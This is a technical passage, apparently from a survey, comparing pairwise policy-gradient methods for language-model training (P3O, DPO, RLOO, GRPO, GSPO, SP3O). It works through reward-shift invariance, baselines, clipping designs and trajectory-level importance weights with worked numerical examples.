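A single pair gives a noisy estimate of these totals. The true advantage of A is 0.1, but one comparison estimates it as 0, +1 or −1, depending on the other answer. In this example, the gradient from one pair has 2.4 times the variance that the same two answers would give with the exact expected reward as the baseline. So P3O replaces a learned baseline, which may be wrong, with a sampled one that is correct on average but noisy. It also needs two answers for every prompt. Wu and colleagues gave P3O and PPO the same number of answers when comparing them, so P3O trained on half as many prompts.

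### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

Wu and colleagues call two reward functions *equivalent* if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+\delta(x)\quad\text{for every answer } y.$$

The shift $\delta(x)$ may be 5 for one prompt and −2 for another. It cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so rewards that differ only by this shift fit any set of comparisons between answers to the same prompt equally well. Rankings of several answers do not determine the shift either, because it also cancels in Plackett–Luce, the usual model for rankings.

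Conversely, if two rewards predict the same probability for every pair of answers to a prompt, they must assign the same reward difference to each pair, because the logistic function is one-to-one. Even unlimited comparisons would therefore determine the reward only up to a shift $\delta(x)$. Scores for answers to different prompts are not comparable, since a suitable shift can make either score higher. Doubling every reward, however, changes the preference probabilities, so the doubled reward is not equivalent to the original, and P3O's updates double as well.

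An algorithm is *invariant*, in Wu and colleagues' terms, if equivalent rewards lead it to identical updates. Their theorem is that P3O and DPO are invariant and PPO is not. It needs these premises:

1. The two rewards are equivalent.
2. Both training runs have the same policy and the same batch of prompts and answers.
3. The updates must match on that batch. Matching on average over many batches does not count.
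4. PPO's value function starts with the same values in both runs.

Adding the same amount to the rewards of both answers leaves P3O's update unchanged, because its gradient contains the reward only as a difference. A penalty for drifting from the base model does not alter this result, because the shift does not affect the penalty. The original DPO learns from a fixed set of human choices and uses no reward function. Wu and colleagues also ran an online version, in which a reward model labels pairs of fresh answers and $y_1$ wins with probability $\mathrm{logistic}(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$. The shift does not change these probabilities, so the same random draws produce the same labels and the same update.

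Adding 5 to every reward in the earlier example causes a problem for PPO. Its value function's prediction of 0.9 was correct before the shift but is now too low.

| Answer | Reward | PPO's advantage | Shifted reward | PPO's advantage after the shift | Pairwise average after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 6 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | −0.9 | 5 | 4.1 | −0.9 |
| C | 2 | 1.1 | 7 | 6.1 | 1.1 |

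B is the worst answer, yet PPO now raises its probability whenever it turns up.

The full proof covers the token-level version of PPO and assumes that the policy and the value function have separate parameters. The reward arrives at the last token, so that token's advantage rises by the full $\delta(x)$. Generalised advantage estimation passes the change back to earlier tokens, multiplying it at each step by the discount factor $\gamma$ and by its parameter $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda\gamma=0.95$ and a shift of 5, the advantage rises by 1.8 for a token 20 places before the end and by 0.03 for one 100 places before.

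### How much a value function repairs

The result depends heavily on what the example assumes about the value function. In Wu and colleagues' derivation for the one-token case, PPO's advantages agree under both rewards exactly when the two value functions differ by $\delta(x)$. If the value function in the example had started at 5.9, the shift would have changed nothing.

Nobody knows $\delta(x)$ in advance, but training the value function reduces the error. If each update removed a tenth of the remaining error, an error of 5 would fall to 1.7 after ten updates and 0.6 after twenty. In language-model training, a given prompt may appear only a few times, so the network's estimate of that prompt's shift has to come largely from other prompts. This is easy when all prompts have the same shift, since one additive term in the network's output can account for it, but harder when the shifts vary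 irregularly.

Until the value function catches up, the main damage is noise. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, give a formula for it. (This is a different team from P3O's.) Apart from an interaction term that they argue is negligible once clipping applies, the variance of an update is proportional to

$$\mathrm{Var}(w)+(\mathbb{E}[w])^2,$$

where $w$ is the reward or advantage that multiplies the gradient. In the three-answer example $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ is 0.49. With a correct value function the mean of $w$ is zero and the total is 0.49. With an error of 5 the total is 25.49, or 52 times as much. Against that, the noise from P3O's sampled baseline, with its factor of 2.4, is small.

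If the whole answer is one action, an error that depends only on the prompt acts as a baseline and does not change the direction of the update averaged over many batches. This no longer holds with the clip, which treats positive and negative advantages differently, because after the shift all three advantages are positive. It also fails in the token-level version when $\lambda\gamma$ is below 1, because an action that ends the answer receives the full shift while one followed by many more tokens receives almost none. An unabsorbed positive shift therefore favours short answers, and a negative one favours long answers.

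Reward normalisation helps only with a shift that all prompts share. If every reward is shifted by 5, subtracting the batch average removes the shift completely. But if half the prompts are shifted by +5 and the other half by −5, with the answers to each prompt distributed as in the example, the shifts average to zero and both remain. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation as well makes matters worse, because the shifts raise the standard deviation from 0.7 to about 5.05. A real gap of one point between two answers then becomes 0.20 after division instead of 1.43.

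Normalising within each prompt removes $\delta(x)$ exactly, but it requires at least two answers per prompt, which P3O already has. Alternatively, a developer can fix the shift while training the reward model by constraining the average reward to zero, an option Wu and colleagues mention. This removes the arbitrary shift if the constraint holds for each prompt separately, because it then selects one member of every set of equivalent rewards. A constraint over the whole dataset fixes only a single constant, so the shift can still vary between prompts. PPO still needs a value function even with a per-prompt constraint, because the expected reward on each prompt changes as the policy improves.

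The theorem is correct, but it concerns an error that a good value function removes over time, and it does not give the size of that error in real reward models. Wu and colleagues didn't measure that size either. Their experiments compared complete algorithms and varied the clip and the KL penalty. Training PPO and P3O on a deliberately shifted reward would have been a more direct test.

### The same direction as DPO, with a different weight

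DPO also raises one answer relative to another. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log\,\mathrm{logistic}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l)}\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base model and $\beta$ sets how strongly DPO resists drift from it. Write $h$ for the difference between the two logarithms, which measures how far training has already separated the pair. A step that reduces the loss moves the policy along

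$$\beta\,\mathrm{logistic}(-\beta h)\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}.$$

Wu and colleagues include an additional factor of one half, which affects only the step size. DPO uses the same gradient of the log ratio as P3O but multiplies it by a different coefficient. P3O's coefficient contains the reward gap, while DPO's contains no reward and shrinks as the policy comes to favour the preferred answer.

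The online version of DPO makes the comparison sharper. Let $D$ be the reward gap $r(y_1)-r(y_2)$, and let $h$ now refer to $y_1$ and $y_2$ in that order. The answer $y_1$ wins with probability $\mathrm{logistic}(D)$, and averaging DPO's step over the two possible labels gives $\nabla\log(\pi_\theta(y_1)/\pi_\theta(y_2))$ a weight of

$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{logistic}(D)-\mathrm{logistic}(\beta h)\big].$$

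P3O subtracts its KL penalty from the reward. The penalty has to be specific to each answer, since a penalty common to both would cancel. With ratios of 1 and a penalty of $\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y))$, P3O's weight is

$$\tfrac12\,(D-\beta h).$$

The two weights always have the same sign, and both reach zero when $\beta h=D$. On a single pair, P3O and online DPO therefore favour the same answer and stop at the same point, but their weights differ in size. At the start of training, when $h=0$, P3O's weights for reward gaps of 1, 3 and 6 are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 6. For DPO the ratio is about 1 : 1.96 : 2.15, because the logistic curve flattens. P3O's weight reflects the full size of a large gap, which also leaves it more exposed to a reward model that gives one answer an extreme score by mistake.

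These weights can change the outcome when many pairs contribute to one update. If A, B and C keep their probabilities but their rewards become 3, 0 and 9, A beats B by 3 and loses to C by 6. A's reward is slightly below the expected reward of 3.3, so P3O lowers A's logit. DPO gives the two gaps almost equal weight, and A is paired with B more often than with C, so DPO raises A's logit.

The same caution applies to *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on a related method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The paper proves that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards and no clip has the same pairwise gradients as DPO up to positive weights. The two methods' gradients therefore point in the same direction for each pair, but their sums over all pairs may point in different directions.

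Wu and colleagues hypothesize that the difference in weights explains why DPO usually reaches higher rewards than PPO but drifts further from the base model. In their view, DPO pulls the policy towards a target regardless of the reward along the way, whereas a policy gradient improves the reward at each step.

### Baselines from more than two answers

Wu and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether the gradient could accommodate more than two answers. One way to do so already existed. *Back to Basics* (2024) applies to language models an estimator that it credits to Kool and others (2019), called REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO. The policy writes $k$ answers to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others:

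$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[r(y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r(y_j)\Big]\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i).$$

Leaving out the answer's own reward makes the baseline independent of that answer, which keeps the estimate exactly unbiased, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The method also doesn't need to keep a value network in memory, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes as an advantage over PPO.

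With $k=2$ the formula becomes

$$\tfrac12\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\nabla\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)},$$

which is P3O's gradient on fresh samples, where both ratios are 1. For larger $k$, rearranging the sum shows that RLOO averages P3O's term over every possible pair. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. So without its ratios and its clip P3O is the smallest case of an older estimator, and what it introduced in 2023 was the clipped pairwise objective for reuse of old data.

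Larger groups reduce the noise in the baseline. In the three-answer example, with the total number of answers held fixed, pairs give 2.4 times the variance of an exact baseline, groups of four 1.5 times and groups of sixteen 1.1 times. But pairs cover eight times as many prompts as groups of sixteen for the same number of answers.

GRPO uses a PPO-style clipped objective. To compute an answer's advantage, it subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the answer's own reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Before the division, including the answer's own reward only multiplies RLOO's advantage by $(k-1)/k$. *SocialRL* (2026) likewise finds that the correction for reusing the group's mean shrinks in proportion to one over the group size. Subtracting the average also removes $\delta(x)$, so GRPO's advantages are the same under equivalent rewards.

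Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. In a group of two, the standard deviation is half the gap between the rewards, and each reward is also half the gap from the average. The better answer therefore always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whether the gap is 0.01 or 10 (ignoring the small constant that GRPO adds to avoid dividing by zero). This discards the size of the gap, which P3O keeps. For A, B and C with their original rewards, the average advantages become 0.1, −0.7 and 0.8, while the true values are 0.1, −0.9 and 1.1.

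If answers are simply right or wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0, nothing is lost, because every nonzero gap is 1. Wu, Ma and colleagues study this case and prove that if the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, the average advantage in groups of two is $1-p$ for a right answer and $-p$ for a wrong one. These are the ordinary advantages, which the pairwise policy gradient also gives. Large groups give the same values divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which multiplies the advantages by 3.3 on a prompt the policy solves one time in ten and by 2 on one it solves half the time. Wu, Ma and colleagues leave open whether the extra weight on hard and easy prompts is useful.

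In a paper subtitled *Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*, Wu, Ma and colleagues argue that GRPO works by contrasting right answers with wrong ones, and owes little to an accurate baseline. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar form, in which GRPO maximises the difference between the average clipped ratios of the right and wrong answers. Wu, Ma and colleagues attribute the lower noise to correlation. Because one model wrote both answers to the same prompt, their gradients share some noise, and subtraction removes part of it. They expect the method to be less effective in training from scratch, where samples may have little in common. For gradients of equal variance, plain subtraction reduces the variance only if the correlation is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 40 per cent of that of the right answer's gradient alone, and at 0.2 it rises to 160 per cent.

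One study trained three language models on mathematics problems and compared groups of two answers per prompt with groups of sixteen on five benchmarks. Groups of two used an eighth as many answers and 21 per cent of the training time, and reached 98.1 per cent of the average performance of groups of sixteen. The larger groups had higher mean accuracy in 19 of 25 comparisons, by less than three points in all but two of them. A pair provides no training signal when both answers are right or both are wrong, which happens 82 per cent of the time if the policy is right 90 per cent of the time. Drawing new answers to replace such pairs let groups of two overtake groups of sixteen in a longer run on one dataset.

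Small groups did less well in other experiments. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the surrogate objective fluctuated less as the group size increased from two to four to eight. A stronger KL penalty can offset the noise, but it slows learning if it is too strong. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers groups of 4 to 32 on models with 7 billion parameters. For the same number of distinct samples, groups of 32 had the lowest test loss. For the same amount of computation, small groups did better on low budgets and large groups on high ones. This is consistent with the results of Wu, Ma and colleagues, whose groups of two needed far less computation and performed slightly worse.

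This evidence supports pairs as an efficient choice, but it applies only indirectly to P3O. The GRPO objective in *It Takes Two* applies a ratio to each token and averages over the length of the answer, while P3O uses one ratio for the whole answer. The paper's proofs and experiments cover only right-or-wrong rewards, and Wu, Ma and colleagues leave continuous rewards to future work. P3O's reward model gives continuous scores, so exact ties are rare and the size of the gap between two scores is useful information, which GRPO would discard with a group of two.

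## Where the clip goes when outputs come in pairs

PPO clips one probability ratio per sample. A pair has two ratios, one for each member, so there is a choice of what to clip. For P3O, Wu and colleagues tried clipping each answer's ratio by itself and also clipping the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. In SP3O, Assmus and colleagues clip the ratio at every step of a segment. (HPI-Clip makes its comparisons before it computes an advantage for each action, so it keeps PPO's single ratio.)

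### Clipping each answer separately

Let $D=r(y_1)-r(y_2)$ for two answers to the same prompt, with ratios $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. P3O's separate form maximises

$$L_{\text{sep}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(c_1\rho_1,\ c_1\,\mathrm{clip}(\rho_1,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\big)+\min\big(c_2\rho_2,\ c_2\,\mathrm{clip}(\rho_2,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\big)\Big],$$

$$c_1=\mathrm{sg}[D\rho_2],\qquad c_2=\mathrm{sg}[-D\rho_1].$$

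The operator sg (*stop-gradient*) leaves the value of the bracketed expression unchanged but sets its gradient to zero. Each half of the objective is then PPO's clipped objective for one answer, with $c$ in place of the advantage.

Without the stop-gradient, the unclipped objective would have zero gradient, because its two halves, $D\rho_1\rho_2$ and $-D\rho_1\rho_2$, sum to zero for every policy. The stop-gradient holds the coefficients constant, so the first half contributes $D\rho_2\nabla\rho_1$ to the gradient and the second contributes $-D\rho_1\nabla\rho_2$. Half their sum is the pairwise policy gradient.

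As in PPO, the minimum keeps the gradient when an answer's probability has moved the wrong way. Wu and colleagues put the minimum outside the average over answers to a prompt in their main text, but apply it to each pair in their appendix. The two versions could differ if a prompt had many pairs, because the main-text version would average pairs that had moved too far with pairs that had not. P3O draws one pair per prompt, so in practice the two versions are the same.

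### Clipping the gap between the answers

The joint form works with the gap between the answers' log-probabilities,

$$g=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)},$$

and keeps it close to $g_{\text{old}}$, the same gap under the sampling policy:

$$L_{\text{joint}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(c\,g,\ c\,\mathrm{clip}(g,\ g_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon,\ g_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon)\big)\Big],\qquad c=\mathrm{sg}[D\rho_1\rho_2].$$

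The gap has moved by $g-g_{\text{old}}=\log(\rho_1/\rho_2)$, so the clip depends only on the quotient of the two ratios. Inside the limits the gradient is again the pairwise one, except that Wu and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, which changes only its size. Without the stop-gradient, differentiating $\rho_1\rho_2$ would add an unwanted term that pushes both probabilities up or down together. The size of that push would depend on $g$, which can be large merely because one answer is longer than the other.

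Suppose the first answer is better by 1, the ratios are 1.3 and 0.9, and $\varepsilon=0.2$. In the separate form, the first answer has $c_1=0.9$, so its unclipped term is $0.9\times1.3=1.17$ and its clipped term is $0.9\times1.2=1.08$. The minimum is the clipped term, which is constant, so the objective stops raising the first answer's probability. The second answer has $c_2=-1.3$, and its ratio of 0.9 is inside the clipping range. Both of its terms are $-1.17$ and the gradient is nonzero, so the objective keeps lowering the second answer's probability until its ratio reaches 0.8.

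In the joint form, the gap has moved by $\log(1.3/0.9)=0.37$, which exceeds the limit of 0.2. The coefficient is positive, so the minimum is again the clipped term, and now neither answer receives a gradient from this pair.

If both ratios are 1.3 instead, the gap is unchanged and the joint clip does not act, although both answers have become 30 per cent more likely. The pair gets a larger update than at the start of the round because $\rho_1\rho_2$ has risen from 1 to 1.69. The separate form stops raising the first answer's probability and pushes the second's back down. The table shows these cases and three others, and $y_1$ is the better answer in all of them.

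| Ratio of $y_1$ | Ratio of $y_2$ | Separate: raises $y_1$ | Separate: lowers $y_2$ | Change in log gap | Joint: moves the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | yes | yes | 0 | yes |
| 1.15 | 0.85 | yes | yes | 0.30 | no |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | no | yes | 0.37 | no |
| 1.30 | 1.30 | no | yes | 0 | yes |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | yes | no | 0 | yes |
| 0.70 | 1.10 | yes | yes | −0.45 | yes |

Updates on other pairs can move the probabilities of both answers in the same direction. In the joint form, only the KL penalty in the reward limits this.

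When the two ratios move in opposite directions, the joint form is stricter. Separate clipping leaves some gradient until the ratios reach 1.2 and 0.8, a change of 0.41 in the log gap, which is about twice what the joint form allows. Comparing the two forms at the same $\varepsilon$ therefore partly compares a tight limit with a loose one.

Both limits are tight for long answers because each ratio covers the whole answer. P3O's answers averaged about 80 tokens in a question-answering test. An answer of that length reaches a ratio of 1.2 when its tokens become only 0.23 per cent more likely on average.

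### The loss in SP3O

SP3O compares two segments of $L$ steps each. Its loss, which training minimises, is

$$L_{\text{SP3O}}(\theta)=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min\Big(D_n\prod_{k=1}^{L}\rho_{n,k}\,q_{n,k},\ \ D_n\prod_{k=1}^{L}\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{n,k})\,\mathrm{clip}(q_{n,k})\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $D_n$ is the estimated return difference for pair $n$, and each clip has the usual range. The two sets of ratios belong to different policies:

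$$\rho_{n,k}=\frac{\pi_\theta(a^1_{n,k}\mid s^1_{n,k})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^1_{n,k}\mid s^1_{n,k})},\qquad q_{n,k}=\frac{\pi_{\text{prev}}(a^2_{n,k}\mid s^2_{n,k})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^2_{n,k}\mid s^2_{n,k})}.$$

The first segment's ratios use the policy under training. The second segment's use $\pi_{\text{prev}}$, the policy as it stood after the previous update.

Assmus and colleagues arrive at this second policy through a small identity. The value of $\pi_{\text{prev}}$ is a fixed number, so subtracting it does not change the gradient:

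$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)=\nabla_\theta\big[J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi_{\text{prev}})\big].$$

Return differences can estimate the difference in value between two policies. The product of the $\rho$'s reweights the first segment as if $\pi_\theta had produced it, and the product of the $q$'s reweights the second as if $\pi_{\text{prev}}$ had. $D$ gives the difference between the segments' returns. Only the first segment's ratios depend on $\theta$, so the gradient runs through that segment alone and the second acts as a baseline.

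This is close to what P3O does with the stop-gradient. In $c_1\rho_1$, P3O freezes the second answer's ratio at its current value, so its second policy is the current policy, held constant. If SP3O used the current policy for both segments and froze nothing, it would estimate $J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi_\theta)$, which is always zero.

Because the gradient runs through only the first segment of a pair, using the pair once would teach the policy nothing about the second. Assmus and colleagues therefore use every pair twice, once as $(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ with $D$ and once as $(\sigma_2,\sigma_1)$ with $-D$. The reversed copy requires no new runs or votes. At the start of a round, when all ratios are 1, the two copies together raise the probability of the better segment and lower that of the worse one with equal weight.

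The formula would also work with other second policies, including the sampling policy itself, for which every $q$ is 1. Assmus and colleagues prefer the previous policy because they want less emphasis on behaviour that training has already learned or corrected. The formula does this when the second segment is the worse one and has become less likely, because its $q$'s are then below 1 and the pair counts for less. But when the second segment is the better one and has become more likely, the pair counts for more. In their tests on three simulated robots, the previous policy did better than the sampling policy on one (Ant) and about equally well on the other two.

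### What a clip on every step allows

The robot experiments use $\varepsilon=0.2$, so a step can become 1.2 times as likely before its clip takes effect. The probability ratios of the steps multiply, so the increase allowed for a whole segment grows exponentially with its length.

| Segment length $L$ | Largest clipped product, one segment | Smallest clipped product, one segment | Largest clipped weight for the pair |
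|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 38 | 0.012 | 1,470 |
| 50 | 9,100 | 0.000014 | 83 million |

These worst cases assume that every step moves to its limit in the same direction. If the log-ratios were independent with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, a typical 50-step segment would change in probability by a factor of about 2. Assmus and colleagues also cap the gradient norm at 0.5, which limits the size of a single update however large the products become. Still, the same $\varepsilon$ that limits a P3O answer to a factor of 1.2 allows a 50-step segment to change by a factor of 9,100, so readers need both $\varepsilon$ and $L$ to judge how far SP3O may move a segment.

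The position of the minimum matters as well. PPO takes a minimum for each action, while SP3O takes one for the whole product. Consider a five-step segment with $D=1$ and an unchanged second segment:

- One ratio is 1.5 and the rest are 1. The unclipped product is 1.5 and the clipped one is 1.2, so the clip applies. The step at 1.5 gets no gradient and the other four continue to rise.
- One ratio is 1.5, another is 0.7 and the rest are 1. The products are 1.05 and 0.96, so the clip applies to both outlying steps. The step at 0.7 belongs to a good segment and has become less likely, but nothing pulls it back. PPO would have corrected it.
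- One ratio is 1.5, another is 0.5 and the rest are 1. The products are 0.75 and 0.96, so the minimum is the unclipped one. The step at 1.5 is past its limit and still goes up.

The second segment can have the same effect. If one ratio in the first segment is 1.3 and one in the second is 0.7, the unclipped product is 0.91 and the clipped product is 0.96, so the clip does not act on the step whose ratio is 1.3. P3O's separate form avoids this because the other answer's ratio multiplies both terms of the minimum and cannot change which is smaller.

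*Holder Policy Optimisation* (2026), which covers several ways of averaging token ratios, makes a simple repair by taking the minimum for each token before combining the ratios. A token with a ratio of 1.5 then counts as 1.2 and contributes no gradient, while a token at 0.7 keeps its value and its gradient.

### One ratio per token or one per sequence

Developers of language models have argued over the same choice without pairs, mostly for GRPO, which gives each token its own ratio and clip. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replaced these with a single ratio for the whole answer. Their method, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios,

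$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and puts $s$ into PPO's clipped objective.

They argue against token ratios because a ratio corrects an average over many samples, but the data contains only one sampled token at each position in an answer. In their view, token ratios therefore correct nothing and add noise that builds up over long answers. They conclude that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward, which is the whole answer. By the same reasoning, a comparison between two whole answers calls for one ratio per answer, as in P3O.

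P3O's ratio has no root, however. Zheng and colleagues added one because otherwise a few tokens can swing the ratio wildly, and answers of different lengths need different clip ranges. The root keeps the ratio so close to 1 that the clip range has to be tiny. They let $s$ fall 0.0003 below 1 or rise 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO's token ratios. Once the root is undone, the upper limit on the whole answer's ratio is 1.22 for 500 tokens and 7.4 for 5,000, whereas P3O's is 1.2 at any length.

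Zheng and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters using GSPO and GRPO. They report that GSPO improved the model more on mathematics and programming tasks for the same amount of computation, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. After one update, about 10 per cent of the parts used for the same answer had changed, which made token ratios jump. GRPO, unlike GSPO, needed a special procedure to converge on this model. Zheng and colleagues work on Alibaba's Qwen models and GSPO is their own method, though they say they tuned GRPO's clip ranges carefully.

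Clipping the whole answer can remove the gradient from every token because of a change in just one. Suppose one token in a good 1,000-token answer becomes three times as likely and the rest stay the same. Then $s=3^{1/1000}\approx1.0011$, which exceeds GSPO's limit, so all 1,000 tokens lose their gradient. GRPO would drop only the token that changed. *ESPO* (2025) agrees that token ratios are noisy but argues that GSPO's narrow range clips many samples and slows improvement. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that sharing one ratio makes it harder to distinguish which tokens deserve credit.

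*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a compromise, GMPO, which clips each token's ratio and then takes the geometric mean. The tokens inside the range then keep their gradient, as *SignalReasoner* (2026) explains. GMPO's range is wide, from $e^{-0.4}$ to $e^{0.4}$, or 0.67 to 1.49. Its developers found that clipping the whole sequence with the same range let the ratios spread further than clipping each token did.

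GMPO is the nearest relative of SP3O's loss, since both clip each step before combining the steps. GMPO also takes a root of the product, which would keep the combined ratio of a 50-step segment at or below 1.2 when $\varepsilon=0.2$. SP3O's loss has no root, so the limit is 9,100. A narrower clipping range per step also lowers the limit. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests a variant that limits each token's log-ratio to 0.05 in either direction before summing, which allows a factor of about 12 over 50 tokens. Its ratios compare the policy with a fixed reference and do not correct for the sampling policy, but the arithmetic is the same. *HISPO* (2026) takes an intermediate approach and divides each answer into segments, on the grounds that GSPO treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit.

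In GSPO, the ratio may matter only for deciding when to clip. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports runs that kept the sequence-level clip but no longer multiplied the gradient by $s$. Their learning curves mostly overlapped with those of the full method. The paper calls this result preliminary, and if the clip range was around 0.0004, most of the removed weights would have been almost exactly 1. The finding probably doesn't apply to SP3O on long segments, where the weights may be far from 1.

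Another option is to let clipped tokens keep some gradient. *Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the tokens PPO clips are often ones where the model is trying something new, and that clipping bad answers makes the model repeat its mistakes before it learns from them. It replaces the constant $1+\varepsilon$ in the clipped term with $(1+\varepsilon)\,\rho/\mathrm{sg}[\rho]$, which has the same value, since $\rho/\mathrm{sg}[\rho]$ equals 1, but a nonzero gradient. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a good token at a ratio of 1.5 gets a gradient weight of 1.2, where PPO would give 0 and an unclipped objective 1.5. The drawback is that the gradient no longer drops to zero when the ratio moves too far.

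The language-model experiments in the SP3O paper mix these designs. For both SP3O and P3O, Assmus and colleagues averaged log-probabilities over the length of each sentence or continuation, and they used P3O's separate form. That average produces GSPO's ratio, but they kept $\varepsilon=0.2$, which is 500 times GSPO's upper range. A 64-token continuation could therefore become about 117,000 times as likely before the clip took effect. They also kept the base model in the denominator throughout training, although the texts came from the current policy. As a result, the clip limited total drift from the base model instead of movement within one round, and the ratio did not correct for old data.

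### Choosing the clip range by preference

Preferences can also set the size of the clip. *A Dynamical Clipping Approach with Task Feedback for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Preference based Proximal Policy Optimization, or Pb-PPO, a name easily confused with P3O. Pb-PPO keeps PPO's objective and value function but picks a new $\varepsilon$ from a list of candidates in each round of training. It picks the candidate whose past results, plus a bonus for having been tried less often, are highest. The "preference" is usually the task's own return, measured over a few test runs after each update. In a second version, a reward model trained on human comparisons scores those runs.

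With the task's return as feedback, Pb-PPO averaged 3,315 across four simulated robots, while the best of three fixed clip ranges averaged 2,221. (The averages printed in the paper for the fixed ranges are lower than the averages of its results for the four robots.) Zhang and colleagues tried human feedback on one robot, Hopper. Training was stable, but they concede that the results were not obviously better and that training converged more slowly. In this version, the comparisons affect only how far each update may go, and PPO still uses numerical rewards to determine the update's direction.

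## Comparing whole trajectories when actions change the state

P3O treats an answer as one action. Unlike an answer, a robot's trajectory also depends on chance and on how earlier actions changed the state. Assmus and colleagues argue that DPO and P3O extend to Markov decision processes only if transitions are deterministic, as they are when a model adds tokens to a text. Their claim is right for DPO's usual loss but too strong for P3O's gradient.

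### One text, two descriptions

If each token counts as an action, the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

In the bandit description, the whole answer is a single action, and its probability is the product of its token probabilities. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats the bandit as a Markov decision process with a horizon of 1. The bandit and token-by-token descriptions give each answer the same probability and score, so they agree on which policy is best. They differ in how an algorithm can divide the credit for a score among the tokens.

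The bandit description is simple, but it gives every token in an answer the same credit. The gradient of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the sum of the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities, and the answer's reward multiplies all of them equally. If an 80-token summary loses a comparison because of one wrong number, the update lowers the probability of all 80 tokens. The probabilities of the good tokens rise again only when those tokens appear in other answers that win.

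Treating each token as an action allows different updates for different tokens, but evaluators judge whole answers. PPO uses a value function to estimate how much each token contributes, and those estimates introduce errors. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) see a contradiction in the usual pipeline, which treats the whole answer as a single bandit action when learning the reward but then optimises that reward token by token.

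The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that DPO's original derivation uses the bandit description and leaves credit for individual tokens implicit. A model trained with DPO may still learn some token-level credit assignment. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, raised the salary from 38k to 250k and changed the entry-level position to a management one. They then computed $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{base}})$ for each token under a model that DPO had trained on whole summaries. The values changed noticeably for the altered words and stayed similar for the other tokens. They present this as qualitative evidence from a few examples.

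Text generation can also have random transitions when something other than the model adds to the text. In the agent tasks of *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024), the next state combines the model's output with feedback from the environment. The transition is deterministic if that feedback comes from a calculator, which always gives the same reply to the same input, but it may be random if the feedback comes from a person.

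### Estimating values from another policy's trajectories

SP3O's first lemma estimates the difference in value between two policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, from trajectories that a third policy produced. The third is the sampling policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Under any policy $\pi$, a trajectory $\tau$ of $H$ steps has probability

$$P_\pi(\tau)=d_0(s_1)\,\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\prod_{t=1}^{H-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

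where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. Dividing this by the same trajectory's probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$ removes every factor that belongs to the environment:

$$w_\pi(\tau)=\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_{\pi_{\text{old}}}(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

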